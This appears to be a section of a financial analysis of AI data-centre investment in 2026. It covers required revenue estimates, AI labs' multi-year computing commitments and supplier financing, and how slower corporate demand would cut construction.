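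The chips could also last five years but earn most of their money early, in which case a weak first year would do much more damage than a weak fifth. If the equipment's earnings after running costs fell by 20% a year, the data centres built in 2026 would need about $285 billion of revenue in their first year and about $146 billion in their fifth, under the loan method with the same 10% return.

The recent evidence favours the operators, since chip rents rose in November 2026, but old chips are easy to rent out when customers can't get new ones. Nobody knows how much a five-year-old AI chip would earn if the operators had built too many data centres, and Burry's critics most need to address that possibility.

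Profits don't yet reflect most of the spending, whichever estimate of the equipment's life is correct. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Given Google's mix of equipment and buildings, that quarter's purchases will add about $1.6 billion to depreciation each quarter once they are in use. A year of spending at that pace would raise quarterly depreciation from $8.4 billion to nearly $15 billion, before subtracting older equipment that becomes fully depreciated.

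The builders have already spent the cash, however. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30%, but its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was negative for the second quarter in a row. It raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares. Fitzgerald calculates that the four big builders' combined free cash flow over 12 months fell 70% from a year earlier, to $62 billion.

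### Other estimates

Two estimates from late 2025 are still widely quoted. In September, Bain calculated that AI companies would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 and would probably fall $800 billion short. In November, JPMorgan estimated that earning a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, which it equated to almost $35 a month from every iPhone user.

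Bain's figure is three times as high as JPMorgan's mainly because the two used different methods. Bain expected the industry to need about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year and assumed that cloud companies can sustainably spend about a quarter of their revenue on building. The rest has to cover their profit and all their other costs, such as programmers and salespeople. JPMorgan calculated only how much revenue would give investors their return.

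The four big builders plan to spend $730 billion in 2026, 46% more than Bain expected the whole industry to need each year by 2030. At Bain's ratio of revenue to capital spending, sustaining that level would require $2.9 trillion of revenue a year. That ratio may no longer be a good guide, because the companies now spend much more on building for each dollar of revenue. Rijo calculates that Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from 23% of its revenue to 40% in a year.

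The simple method from earlier in this section gives an answer between the two. If the companies kept building at 2026's pace for five years, they would need about $1.25 trillion in revenue a year by the end, because each of the five years' worth of data centres would need $250 billion a year.

| Estimate | Required revenue | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bain, September 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | $500 billion of building a year, at a quarter of revenue |
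| JPMorgan, November 2025 | $650 billion a year, indefinitely | 10% return on AI investment through 2030 |
| Gartner, October 2026 | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 | 12% return, plus financing costs |
| Simple method | $1.25 trillion a year after five years | $730 billion of building a year, 10% return |

### Gartner's warning

In October 2026 Gartner warned that over $3.5 trillion spent on AI infrastructure could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030. An impaired asset can no longer earn back its cost, so its owner has to write it down, which means recording it at a lower value and taking the loss (Dina, 2026, *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk*). Gartner is describing what could happen if providers keep spending at their current pace, not forecasting $3.5 trillion of losses.

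Data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). Gartner expects their data centres to account for no more than $3.6 trillion of business and consumer AI revenue over the same period, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. If spending continues on this path, Gartner doesn't expect owners to earn a 12% return until the end of 2032 at the earliest.

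Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, adds that Gartner expects total AI revenue to reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030", with no more than 30% of it going towards infrastructure. The $4.4 trillion is probably revenue for 2030 alone, because if it covered all the years to 2030, the $3.6 trillion for data centres would be 82% of it. If so, data-centre owners would receive up to $1.3 trillion that year.

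Gartner's $8.5 trillion is also hard to reconcile with its forecast of $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030. Customers wouldn't have to repay all of that spending by 2030, because a data centre that opens in 2030 has most of its working life ahead of it. If they did, the remaining $1 trillion would seem too small to cover financing costs and a 12% return, let alone electricity.

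As a rough check using the simple method, suppose spending is $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2027, $1.35 trillion in 2028, $1.6 trillion in 2029 and $1.95 trillion in 2030, which fits Gartner's totals. If each year's data centres start to earn money the year after and investors want a 12% return, the owners need about $5.2 trillion of revenue through 2030. That is $1.6 trillion more than the $3.6 trillion Gartner forecasts. This gap is about a third of the one that made headlines, but it would still be enough to cause large losses.

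Gartner's revenue forecast may also be too low. Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. A year ago, Gartner (2025) forecast $37.5 billion for 2026, 55% of it for inference. Yet the combined revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud was about $39 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase of about $157 billion at an annual rate. Much of that increase came from ordinary cloud services or finished AI models, which Gartner may count separately. But if even a third of it came from renting out AI computing, that would be about $52 billion a year, more than Gartner's forecast for all such spending in 2026.

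The danger is greatest for neoclouds. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030 because they need to earn a return soon, whereas a hyperscaler can fund its AI spending from other income for years. Vellante considers 2029 the riskiest year and sees a danger if the supply of computing catches up with demand before companies have learned to use it productively.

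### How much has to come from companies

Not all of the $250 billion has to come from corporate AI budgets. Meta, for example, earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue from advertising, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta can earn a return on its AI spending by showing people advertisements they are more likely to click on, even if no company buys tokens from it.

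Google does both. Its cloud business brought in $30.7 billion in the quarter, while search, YouTube and its other services brought in $96.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Some of the cloud revenue doesn't come from Google's data centres, because Google now sells customers complete systems built around its own AI chips.

The spending can be roughly divided by whom it serves. Suppose that half of Google's $200 billion serves cloud customers and half serves Google itself. AWS would account for about $143 billion of Amazon's plan. All of Microsoft's $170 billion could count as serving cloud and business-software customers, though this slightly overstates their share, because Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows that devices and consumer products brought in 17% of its revenue.

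On these assumptions, cloud and business customers would have to support 57% of the construction by providing about $142 billion of the required revenue. Google's and Meta's own services would have to generate $82 billion, and Amazon's shops, deliveries and satellites the remaining $26 billion.

Not all of the $142 billion comes from companies. The AI labs rent much of this computing with money from consumers and investors as well as companies. Governments also buy cloud computing, and Amazon's latest list of new customers includes NATO. One guess at who ultimately supplies the $142 billion is 65% from companies, 20% from people who pay for chatbots, 10% from investors who fund the labs' research, and 5% from governments.

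| Who ultimately pays | Required revenue a year |
|---|---|
| Companies, directly or through labs and software vendors | $92 billion |
| Advertising and other services at Google and Meta | $82 billion |
| Consumers, through AI labs | $28 billion |
| Amazon's other businesses | $26 billion |
| Investors, through the labs' research | $14 billion |
| Governments | $7 billion |

The table includes only money that reaches data-centre owners, so a dollar that passes from a company through Anthropic to Google appears once, in the first row. Advertisers are mostly companies too, but they pay from their marketing budgets, which a cap on engineers' tokens doesn't affect.

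Companies' AI budgets would therefore have to supply about 37% of the total. Their share would be 28% if they supplied only half of the money from cloud and business customers, and 45% if they supplied 80% of it. Corporate AI spending is probably the largest single source of revenue, but a weak year for corporate budgets alone wouldn't remove most of it.

The amounts look less impossible next to recent growth. At the third quarter's rate, Google's search revenue and Meta's advertising revenue together grew by about $79 billion a year, close to the $82 billion the two companies need from their own services. But better AI probably accounts for only part of this growth, and the extra advertising brings extra costs. Meta told investors that its AI product, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run. The company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but until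 then Muse may add more to costs than to revenue.

The $157 billion annual increase at the three large clouds is also slightly more than the $142 billion that cloud and business customers would need to supply. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary computing and storage, so some of the revenue that AI brings in isn't labelled as AI revenue. But the increase already has to pay for earlier data centres. The clouds would need another increase of about the same size to pay for 2026's construction, and a larger one for 2027's.

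Large companies' use of AI through the cloud is growing fast. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as they had a year earlier. Amazon didn't give the amount in dollars, so the growth may have started from a small base. In May, Gartner (2026) wrote that large companies "have yet to really flex their spending potential" and mostly favoured small improvements in efficiency over disruptive change.

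If companies bought all of the $92 billion through labs, they would have to pay the labs about $159 billion a year. The median firm in Ramp's October data spent $196 per employee at an annual rate. At that level, reaching $159 billion would take about 810 million employees, roughly five times the American workforce. At $801 a month per employee, the level of Ramp's top tenth of firms, it would take about 16.5 million. If every employee spent up to Uber's limit of $1,500 a month for one tool, it would take fewer than nine million.

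## Who has promised to pay for the computing capacity

A data-centre operator that borrows billions for chips and buildings usually wants a customer before building. The biggest customers are AI labs, which reserve computing capacity years ahead and expect to pay for it from revenue they haven't yet earned. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion, Anthropic for $671.5 billion, and Microsoft, the next largest buyer, for $70.9 billion.

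### How operators sell capacity in advance

A typical large contract runs for five to ten years and sets a minimum that the customer owes even if it doesn't use the computers. The operator can show the contract to its lenders, and the customer secures capacity that might otherwise go to a competitor. Anthropic described several such contracts in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The figures in the table come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

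| Supplier | Minimum Anthropic owes | Contract ends | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's computing over the ten years, it would still have to pay the other $30 billion. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity. That could matter because some of the capacity Microsoft rents from other firms has been arriving late.

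Other contracts are much easier to leave. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes two agreements under which Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI, the AI division of the rocket company SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements by the end of March, it would owe at most about $22 billion for December 2026 to June 2027, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

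A contract moves from an operator's backlog into its revenue only as the operator provides the service. A five-year, $50 billion contract adds its full value to the backlog when it is signed and, once the computers are running, about $10 billion a year to revenue. Accounting rules generally let the operator count only amounts that the customer can't cancel without a substantial penalty. AIStockWire's total takes contracts at face value, so it also includes spending that the customer may never have to make.

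Some customers also pay in advance. CoreWeave, the neocloud, had a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September, according to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026). Of that, $132.3 billion was remaining performance obligations, the part that accounting rules define. This included $10.0 billion of deferred revenue, which is money CoreWeave has received for services it still has to provide. Customers can't withhold that money later, so it is the safest part of the backlog, but it won't bring in any more cash to repay CoreWeave's lenders.

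### How much of the backlog comes from two labs

The next table compares the labs' contracts with three suppliers' total backlogs. Microsoft published its total, and *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports the total Amazon gave for its cloud business, AWS, on its October earnings call. Oracle's total is older. AIStockWire puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with Amazon at $248 billion combined. If Anthropic's share is its $110 billion minimum, OpenAI's is about $138 billion.

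| Supplier | Total backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2026 | $677 billion | $250 billion | $45 billion | 44% |
| Amazon (AWS), September 2026 | $578 billion | $138 billion | $110 billion | 43% |
| Oracle, February 2026 | $553 billion | $300 billion | – | 54% |

These shares are probably a little too high, because the labs have already used and paid for some of the capacity they signed for. The shares are still very large for companies with many thousands of customers.

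The labs account for even more of the recent growth. Microsoft's backlog rose by about $286 billion, or 73%, in a year. During that year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed contracts with Microsoft worth $295 billion. The backlog from all of Microsoft's other customers was therefore roughly flat, so the 73% increase is not a sign of growing demand from ordinary companies.

The largest of Anthropic's three minimum commitments is to Google. Anthropic has also agreed to buy computing capacity on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that this will cost another $125–150 billion, some of which will go to other providers of the chips. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of commitments because the price and the amount of capacity could change.

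CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI than Oracle does. AIStockWire puts OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras at a combined $42.4 billion. Even if that entire amount were with CoreWeave, OpenAI would account for less than a third of CoreWeave's backlog.

Some smaller suppliers depend almost entirely on commitments from AI labs. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding It Up* that one lab's commitment to Nscale, a British neocloud, is worth 3,133 times Nscale's annual revenue. If the lab paid late or left, Nscale would have hardly any other income to cover its costs.

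Labs also supply a large part of today's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of the company's total. *Around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. If that share still held in the September quarter, all other customers together bought only about $4 billion of AI from Microsoft.

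Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's 6% on 8 October, after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion rather than $70 billion. The higher figure had come from a different way of counting sales through partners, so OpenAI hadn't lost any customers.

### What the labs owe and what they have

Anthropic's total is larger than AIStockWire's figure for it because Anthropic also counts leases and later contracts. Its amended filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that is estimated payments on leases that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or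 financing.

The payments are spread over almost 20 years, but they rise quickly.

| Period | Due in the period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October. If it had no other costs, that would just about cover the first year's payments, but not the $117 billion a year that follows. Its costs other than computing ran at about $31 billion a year in the third quarter, so it would need annual revenue of about $148 billion to pay for both, or 1.8 times October's level. At the recent rate of growth, it would reach that in less than a year. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet these commitments.

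At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, together about twice what it owes in the first year. It had a small operating loss in the third quarter. In November it went public on terms that would raise up to $64.35 billion, alongside a separate $26 billion share placement, EconoTimes reports. By early December the shares were trading 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini, so Anthropic could probably raise more.

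OpenAI's position looks weaker, although it publishes much less. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) puts its computing commitments at $750 billion. If they all fell due between 2027 and 2030, they would average about $187 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion. Payments will presumably start below that average, and some contracts may run past 2030. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI could avoid paying.

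Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned, and quotes a person familiar with its finances who said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At this year's pace, that would last almost three years. But if revenue stayed at $50 billion and payments reached $187 billion a year, the $137 billion gap would use up the money in less than a year, even if OpenAI had no other costs.

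OpenAI therefore depends on new investors, and they have become harder to find. In early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it wanted. It plans to go public in 2027.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue the computing will produce. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so it expects to do better nine times out of ten. This rule is sensible, but it depends on an accurate forecast. Anthropic has signed or amended $245 billion of contracts since June 2026, by AIStockWire's count, after its fastest quarter of growth. A forecast made after such a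 quarter could easily have been too optimistic, even at the 10th percentile.

### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Several companies that sell computing to Anthropic also provide money it can use to pay them. The table lists the main arrangements since late 2025. Zinner describes those with Google and Amazon, *Anthropic IPO Preview* covers Microsoft and Nvidia, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) covers the chip designer Broadcom.

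| Supplier | Finance for Anthropic | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion of shares, up to $20 billion more | Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets |
| Amazon | $5 billion of shares, up to $15 billion more | Available in $5 billion steps as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | Announced with Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure |
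| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | Part of the same announcement |
| Broadcom | $42 billion of notes | Pays the rent on chips that Broadcom leases to Anthropic |

Rijo puts Google's conditional funding at $30 billion rather than $20 billion, perhaps because Google can buy up to $10 billion of shares in the public offering instead.

Broadcom's notes are the most circular of these deals, because Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also lends it money for the rent. The loans carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $15.4 billion. During those five years, Broadcom would have received only its own money for the rent that the loan covered.

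OpenAI has similar arrangements. Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders and one of its largest suppliers. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in the company and that OpenAI would buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight years.

Suppliers in many industries lend customers the money to buy their products, as carmakers do for drivers and aircraft makers sometimes do for airlines. This is harmless if the customer can repay the loan from its own income, but dangerous if the customer could not have bought the goods without it, because the supplier then reports sales that depend on its own money. Telephone-equipment makers such as Lucent ran into this problem around 2000, when they lent heavily to new network companies that soon went bankrupt.

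The ordinary explanation currently fits Anthropic better. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so investors had to pay for about half of that computing. In the third quarter of 2026, computing cost 58% of its revenue, so customers' payments more than covered it. If Anthropic drew all the money listed in the table, the suppliers would provide $107 billion, or about 24% of what it owes through 2030.

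There is more reason to worry about OpenAI, which spends much more than it earns and covers the difference with money from investors, some of whom are also its suppliers. Anthropic would also become more of a worry if its revenue stopped growing, because its payments for computing capacity will rise regardless.

The conditions on the money could make a bad year worse for Anthropic. Google can hold back funds if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need the money most. Amazon's money becomes available as new computing capacity does, so Anthropic would face new bills at the same time. Cape Fear Advisors says that Amazon's credit facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, so it would end in the spring of 2029.

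Suppliers that own shares in a lab could also lose money on both the shares and their computing contracts if the lab's revenue falls. Fortune gave Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion in June 2026, which made Google's stake of roughly 14% worth about $135 billion. That is more than the minimum Anthropic has to pay for Google's computing until 2033.

### What happens if companies spend less

The labs have committed to paying for computing capacity for years, with very little promised by their own customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers' firm commitments to Anthropic came to about $10.8 billion, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's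 rate. Anthropic's own commitments are more than 80 times as large. It has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would narrow the gap a little.

A company that caps its engineers' spending in January therefore reduces Anthropic's revenue that month, while Anthropic's payments to Google and Amazon stay the same. A rough calculation shows how long Anthropic's reserves could cover the difference. It starts with the $131.9 billion Anthropic had at the end of September, uses the schedule of commitments above, assumes other costs stay at $31 billion a year, and leaves out the money from the share sale.

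| Annual revenue | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall in each later year | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $81 billion | $21 billion | $67 billion | Mid-2029 |
| Falls 30%, to $57 billion | $45 billion | $91 billion | Autumn 2028 |

Revenue would fall by 30% if business customers cut their spending by about 38% and everyone else spent the same. The share sale could add roughly another year in both cases. Anthropic would also cancel whatever contracts it could, probably starting with SpaceXAI, and cut other costs. But the calculation leaves out the extra TPUs. Operators with contracts like these could therefore keep reporting healthy revenue for two or three years after their labs' customers cut back. OpenAI would have less time, because it is already using up its cash without a fall in revenue.

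Lenders and shareholders would react before the labs ran out of money, because they can see revenue weaken long before a payment is late. Suppliers might therefore find it harder to borrow within weeks. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% in a day after the report in early December that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, although OpenAI had not missed a payment.

Labs and suppliers have often changed their contracts, but so far mostly because the labs wanted more capacity. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from about $114.5 billion in the prospectus of 26 October to $121.3 billion in the version filed a week later. Its commitment to Microsoft was $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025 and is now at least $44.9 billion. When OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their whole relationship in October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of computing, and Microsoft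 gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI.

One large customer has reportedly pulled back. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from some agreements with CoreWeave because of late deliveries, but CoreWeave denied that any customer had cancelled. In the same month OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion, so any lost business was soon replaced.

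All of this happened while computing was scarce, and a supplier would have to negotiate differently in a glut. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion a year and can pay only $7 billion. If another customer would rent the same computers for $10 billion, the supplier has no reason to accept less. If the market rent has fallen to $6 billion, the supplier is better off taking the $7 billion and keeping the lab as a customer. It could sue for the rest, but as Zinner points out, a right to payment doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. A widespread cut in corporate AI spending would probably lower the labs' income and the market rent at the same time, so the contracts would protect suppliers least when they couldn't rent the computers to anyone else at the same price.

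## What slower corporate demand would do to construction plans

The AI labs' contracts help pay for capacity that operators have already agreed to supply. Further construction depends on how much operators expect demand for computing to grow, so a modest slowdown in demand can cause a large cut in building.

### Why building can fall while demand still grows

Suppose an operator has 100 units of capacity, all in use, and has to replace 20 of them each year. The number of units it needs to buy is:

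new units = capacity × (growth in demand + share replaced)

If demand grows by 60%, an operator with 100 units needs 60 more for growth and 20 replacements, or 80 in total. If demand grows by 30%, it needs only 50, which is 37.5% fewer.

| Growth in demand | New units needed | Compared with 60% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | |
| 30% | 50 | −37.5% |
| 10% | 30 | −62.5% |
| 0% | 20 | −75% |
| −10% | 10 | −87.5% |

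Economists call this the accelerator effect. It helps explain why orders for machinery rise and fall much more sharply than sales of the goods the machinery makes.

The 37.5% fall is measured against what the operator would have bought with faster growth, not against the previous year's purchases. An operator that has just grown by 60%, from 100 units to 160, needs 48 more units if demand then grows by 30%. It also needs 32 replacements, so it buys 80 units in total, the same as the year before. Its building stays level, but a chipmaker that expected another year of 60% growth would have planned to sell it 128 units. Building falls from one year to the next only if growth drops below 30%. At 10%, the operator would buy 48 units, 40% fewer than the year before.

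Capacity can keep growing even when the pace of construction is flat. An operator that starts with 100 units, retires 20% of its existing capacity each year and buys 80 new units a year increases its capacity by 60% in the first year, 30% in the second and 18% in the third.

By the rough estimate in an earlier section, corporate budgets would have to supply only about 37% of the revenue that data centres need. If corporate demand grew by 30% and the rest by 60%, the operator with 100 units would need 69 new ones, 14% fewer than before. If corporate demand shrank by 10% and the rest still grew by 60%, it would need 54, or 32% fewer. The true effect would probably be larger, because the labs fund some of their research with what companies pay them.

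These sums measure computing, not money, so a negotiated discount wouldn't change them.

### The cloud cost-cutting of 2022–2023

Cloud computing went through a similar slowdown a few years earlier. CIO Dive reported that Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said growth at AWS began to slow in the middle of the third quarter of 2022, as companies of all sizes looked for savings. Growth had already been easing before then. The table takes growth rates for the first and last quarters of 2022 from CIO Dive, the third-quarter rate from TechRadar's *AWS warns customer cloud demand is slowing as Amazon results stutter*, and other figures from the results Amazon published in 2023 and a year later.

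| Quarter | AWS revenue growth on a year earlier | Amazon's capital expenditure over the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 37% | $58.0 billion |
| Q2 2022 | 33% | $59.1 billion |
| Q3 2022 | 27.5% | $59.4 billion |
| Q4 2022 | 20% | $58.3 billion |
| Q1 2023 | 16% | $57.6 billion |
| Q2 2023 | 12% | $54.0 billion |
| Q3 2023 | 12% | $50.2 billion |
| Q4 2023 | 13% | $48.1 billion |
| Q1 2024 | 17% | $49.0 billion |
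| Q2 2024 | 19% | $55.0 billion |

Amazon's yearly capital expenditure fell by 19% between the third quarter of 2022 and the end of 2023, even though AWS kept growing. AWS's quarterly revenue rose 18% over that period, from $20.5 billion to $24.2 billion, but it was adding less revenue each year than before. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $4.9 billion in the year to mid-2022 and by only $2.4 billion in the next.

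Growth began to recover about a year and a half after companies started cutting costs. AWS credited the recovery to customers finishing those cuts, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS results see public cloud giant tap into surging GenAI demand*. But in the second quarter of 2025, Amazon reported that AWS grew by 17.5%, still only about half its rate three years before. A company that finishes cutting waste starts to spend more again, but it may never spend as freely as before.

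The capital expenditure figures cover all of Amazon, including its warehouses. Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic, so much of the fall in spending was probably unrelated to AWS. The precedent is therefore much better evidence of how demand behaves than of how far data-centre construction would fall.

Amazon's recovery after 2022 shows how quickly a rich company can repair its finances. Its trailing 12-month free cash flow rose from −$19.7 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to $36.8 billion at the end of 2023. Lower capital expenditure accounted for only $11 billion of that improvement. The other $45 billion was extra cash from operations, which a company that only rents out AI chips couldn't count on in a slump.

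A slowdown in AI could be worse than the 2022 cloud slowdown in several ways. AWS sold to a very large number of ordinary businesses in 2022, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now account for about 43% of its backlog. Amazon plans to spend more than four times as much in 2026 as it did in 2023. Few neoclouds had borrowed heavily against AI chips at the time of the earlier slowdown, so it didn't leave lenders with many bad loans. The cloud providers were also lucky that generative AI gave them something new to sell just as the cost-cutting ended. If spending on AI itself slows, it's hard to say what new source of demand would follow.

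A more reassuring difference is that the large clouds have waiting lists in late 2026, whereas AWS's growth in 2023 depended mainly on how much customers wanted to buy.

### Who can afford to slow down

The four big builders started 2026 with plenty of spare cash and have used up most of it. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined 12-month free cash flow fell from $151 billion in June to $62 billion in September. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and spending on inventory for its sales of complete AI systems. Microsoft's stayed positive and beat expectations, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide between the biggest spenders.

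All four can still raise money. In one week in late October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). Shareholders were less happy about it, and Alphabet's shares fell about 12% the day after its results, their worst day on record.

Cutting back quickly would be harder than raising money. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of multi-year purchase commitments for equipment, computing capacity and energy, and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't started. Together these equal more than five years of its capital expenditure at 2026's pace. Some of that money would never count as capital expenditure, and some contracts may allow Alphabet to delay or cancel. But a hyperscaler could much more easily decide against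 a new site than stop paying for one it had already ordered.

Oracle has less room to adjust. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.39 billion in the quarter to August. Oracle also has a profitable software business. But by late 2025 it already had more than $100 billion of debt and was spending about $10 billion more in a quarter than its operations brought in. In February, OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's backlog. Oracle can't delay building for OpenAI without breaching their contract, unless OpenAI agrees.

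Neoclouds are growing faster still and have the least protection against slower demand. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, but it made a loss and plans to borrow at least another $4 billion. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that neoclouds in general spend far more cash than they bring in. Ma reports that their borrowing costs have risen sharply.

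Suppose, for example, that a neocloud builds a $10 billion site, borrows $8 billion of the cost at 9%, and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over five years. It owes its lenders about $2.06 billion a year. If customers pay $3.4 billion a year in rent and the site costs $1 billion a year to run, the neocloud keeps about $340 million. A 10% fall in rent would eliminate that surplus. Borrowing at 12% instead of 9% would, with rent unchanged, cut it by nearly half. A hyperscaler that had paid cash for the same site would still have $2.06 billion a year after running costs if rent fell by 10%. That might be a poor return on the investment, but no lender could force the hyperscaler to sell.

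Lenders became more cautious during 2026. Apollo's Torsten Slok tracks how many dollars of orders investors place for each dollar of bonds the big technology companies offer. Masoni (2026) reports in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that this ratio fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. A company selling $10 billion of bonds would have had almost $50 billion of orders in February and less than $20 billion in July. It would still have sold the bonds, but probably at a higher interest rate.

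Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) reports that new AI debt worldwide then fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals vary widely because a few huge deals can dominate them. SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing in the same October week as Microsoft's bond sale, and together the two companies raised nearly three times September's total. Money seems to be available to the strongest borrowers and scarce for others. DIGITIMES's *AI資料中心IPO遇冷 DayOne暫停美國上市計畫* (2026) reports that DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre operator, has shelved its plan to list in the United States.

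Chipmakers' sales depend on how much their customers build each year, which is the quantity that changes most when growth slows. Orders that customers can't cancel would protect chipmakers for a while. A slowdown wouldn't leave them with half-paid data centres, because they don't have to wait years for rent to repay them.

### Three ways demand could weaken

The effect on construction depends on whether operators have a waiting list. The table uses the earlier example of an operator with 100 units, 20 of which need replacing.

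| What happens | Units customers want, before and after | New units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slows to 30% during a shortage | 125, then 162.5 | 82.5 |
| Growth slows to 30% with no shortage | 100, then 130 | 50 |
| Demand falls by 10% with no shortage | 100, then 90 | 10 |

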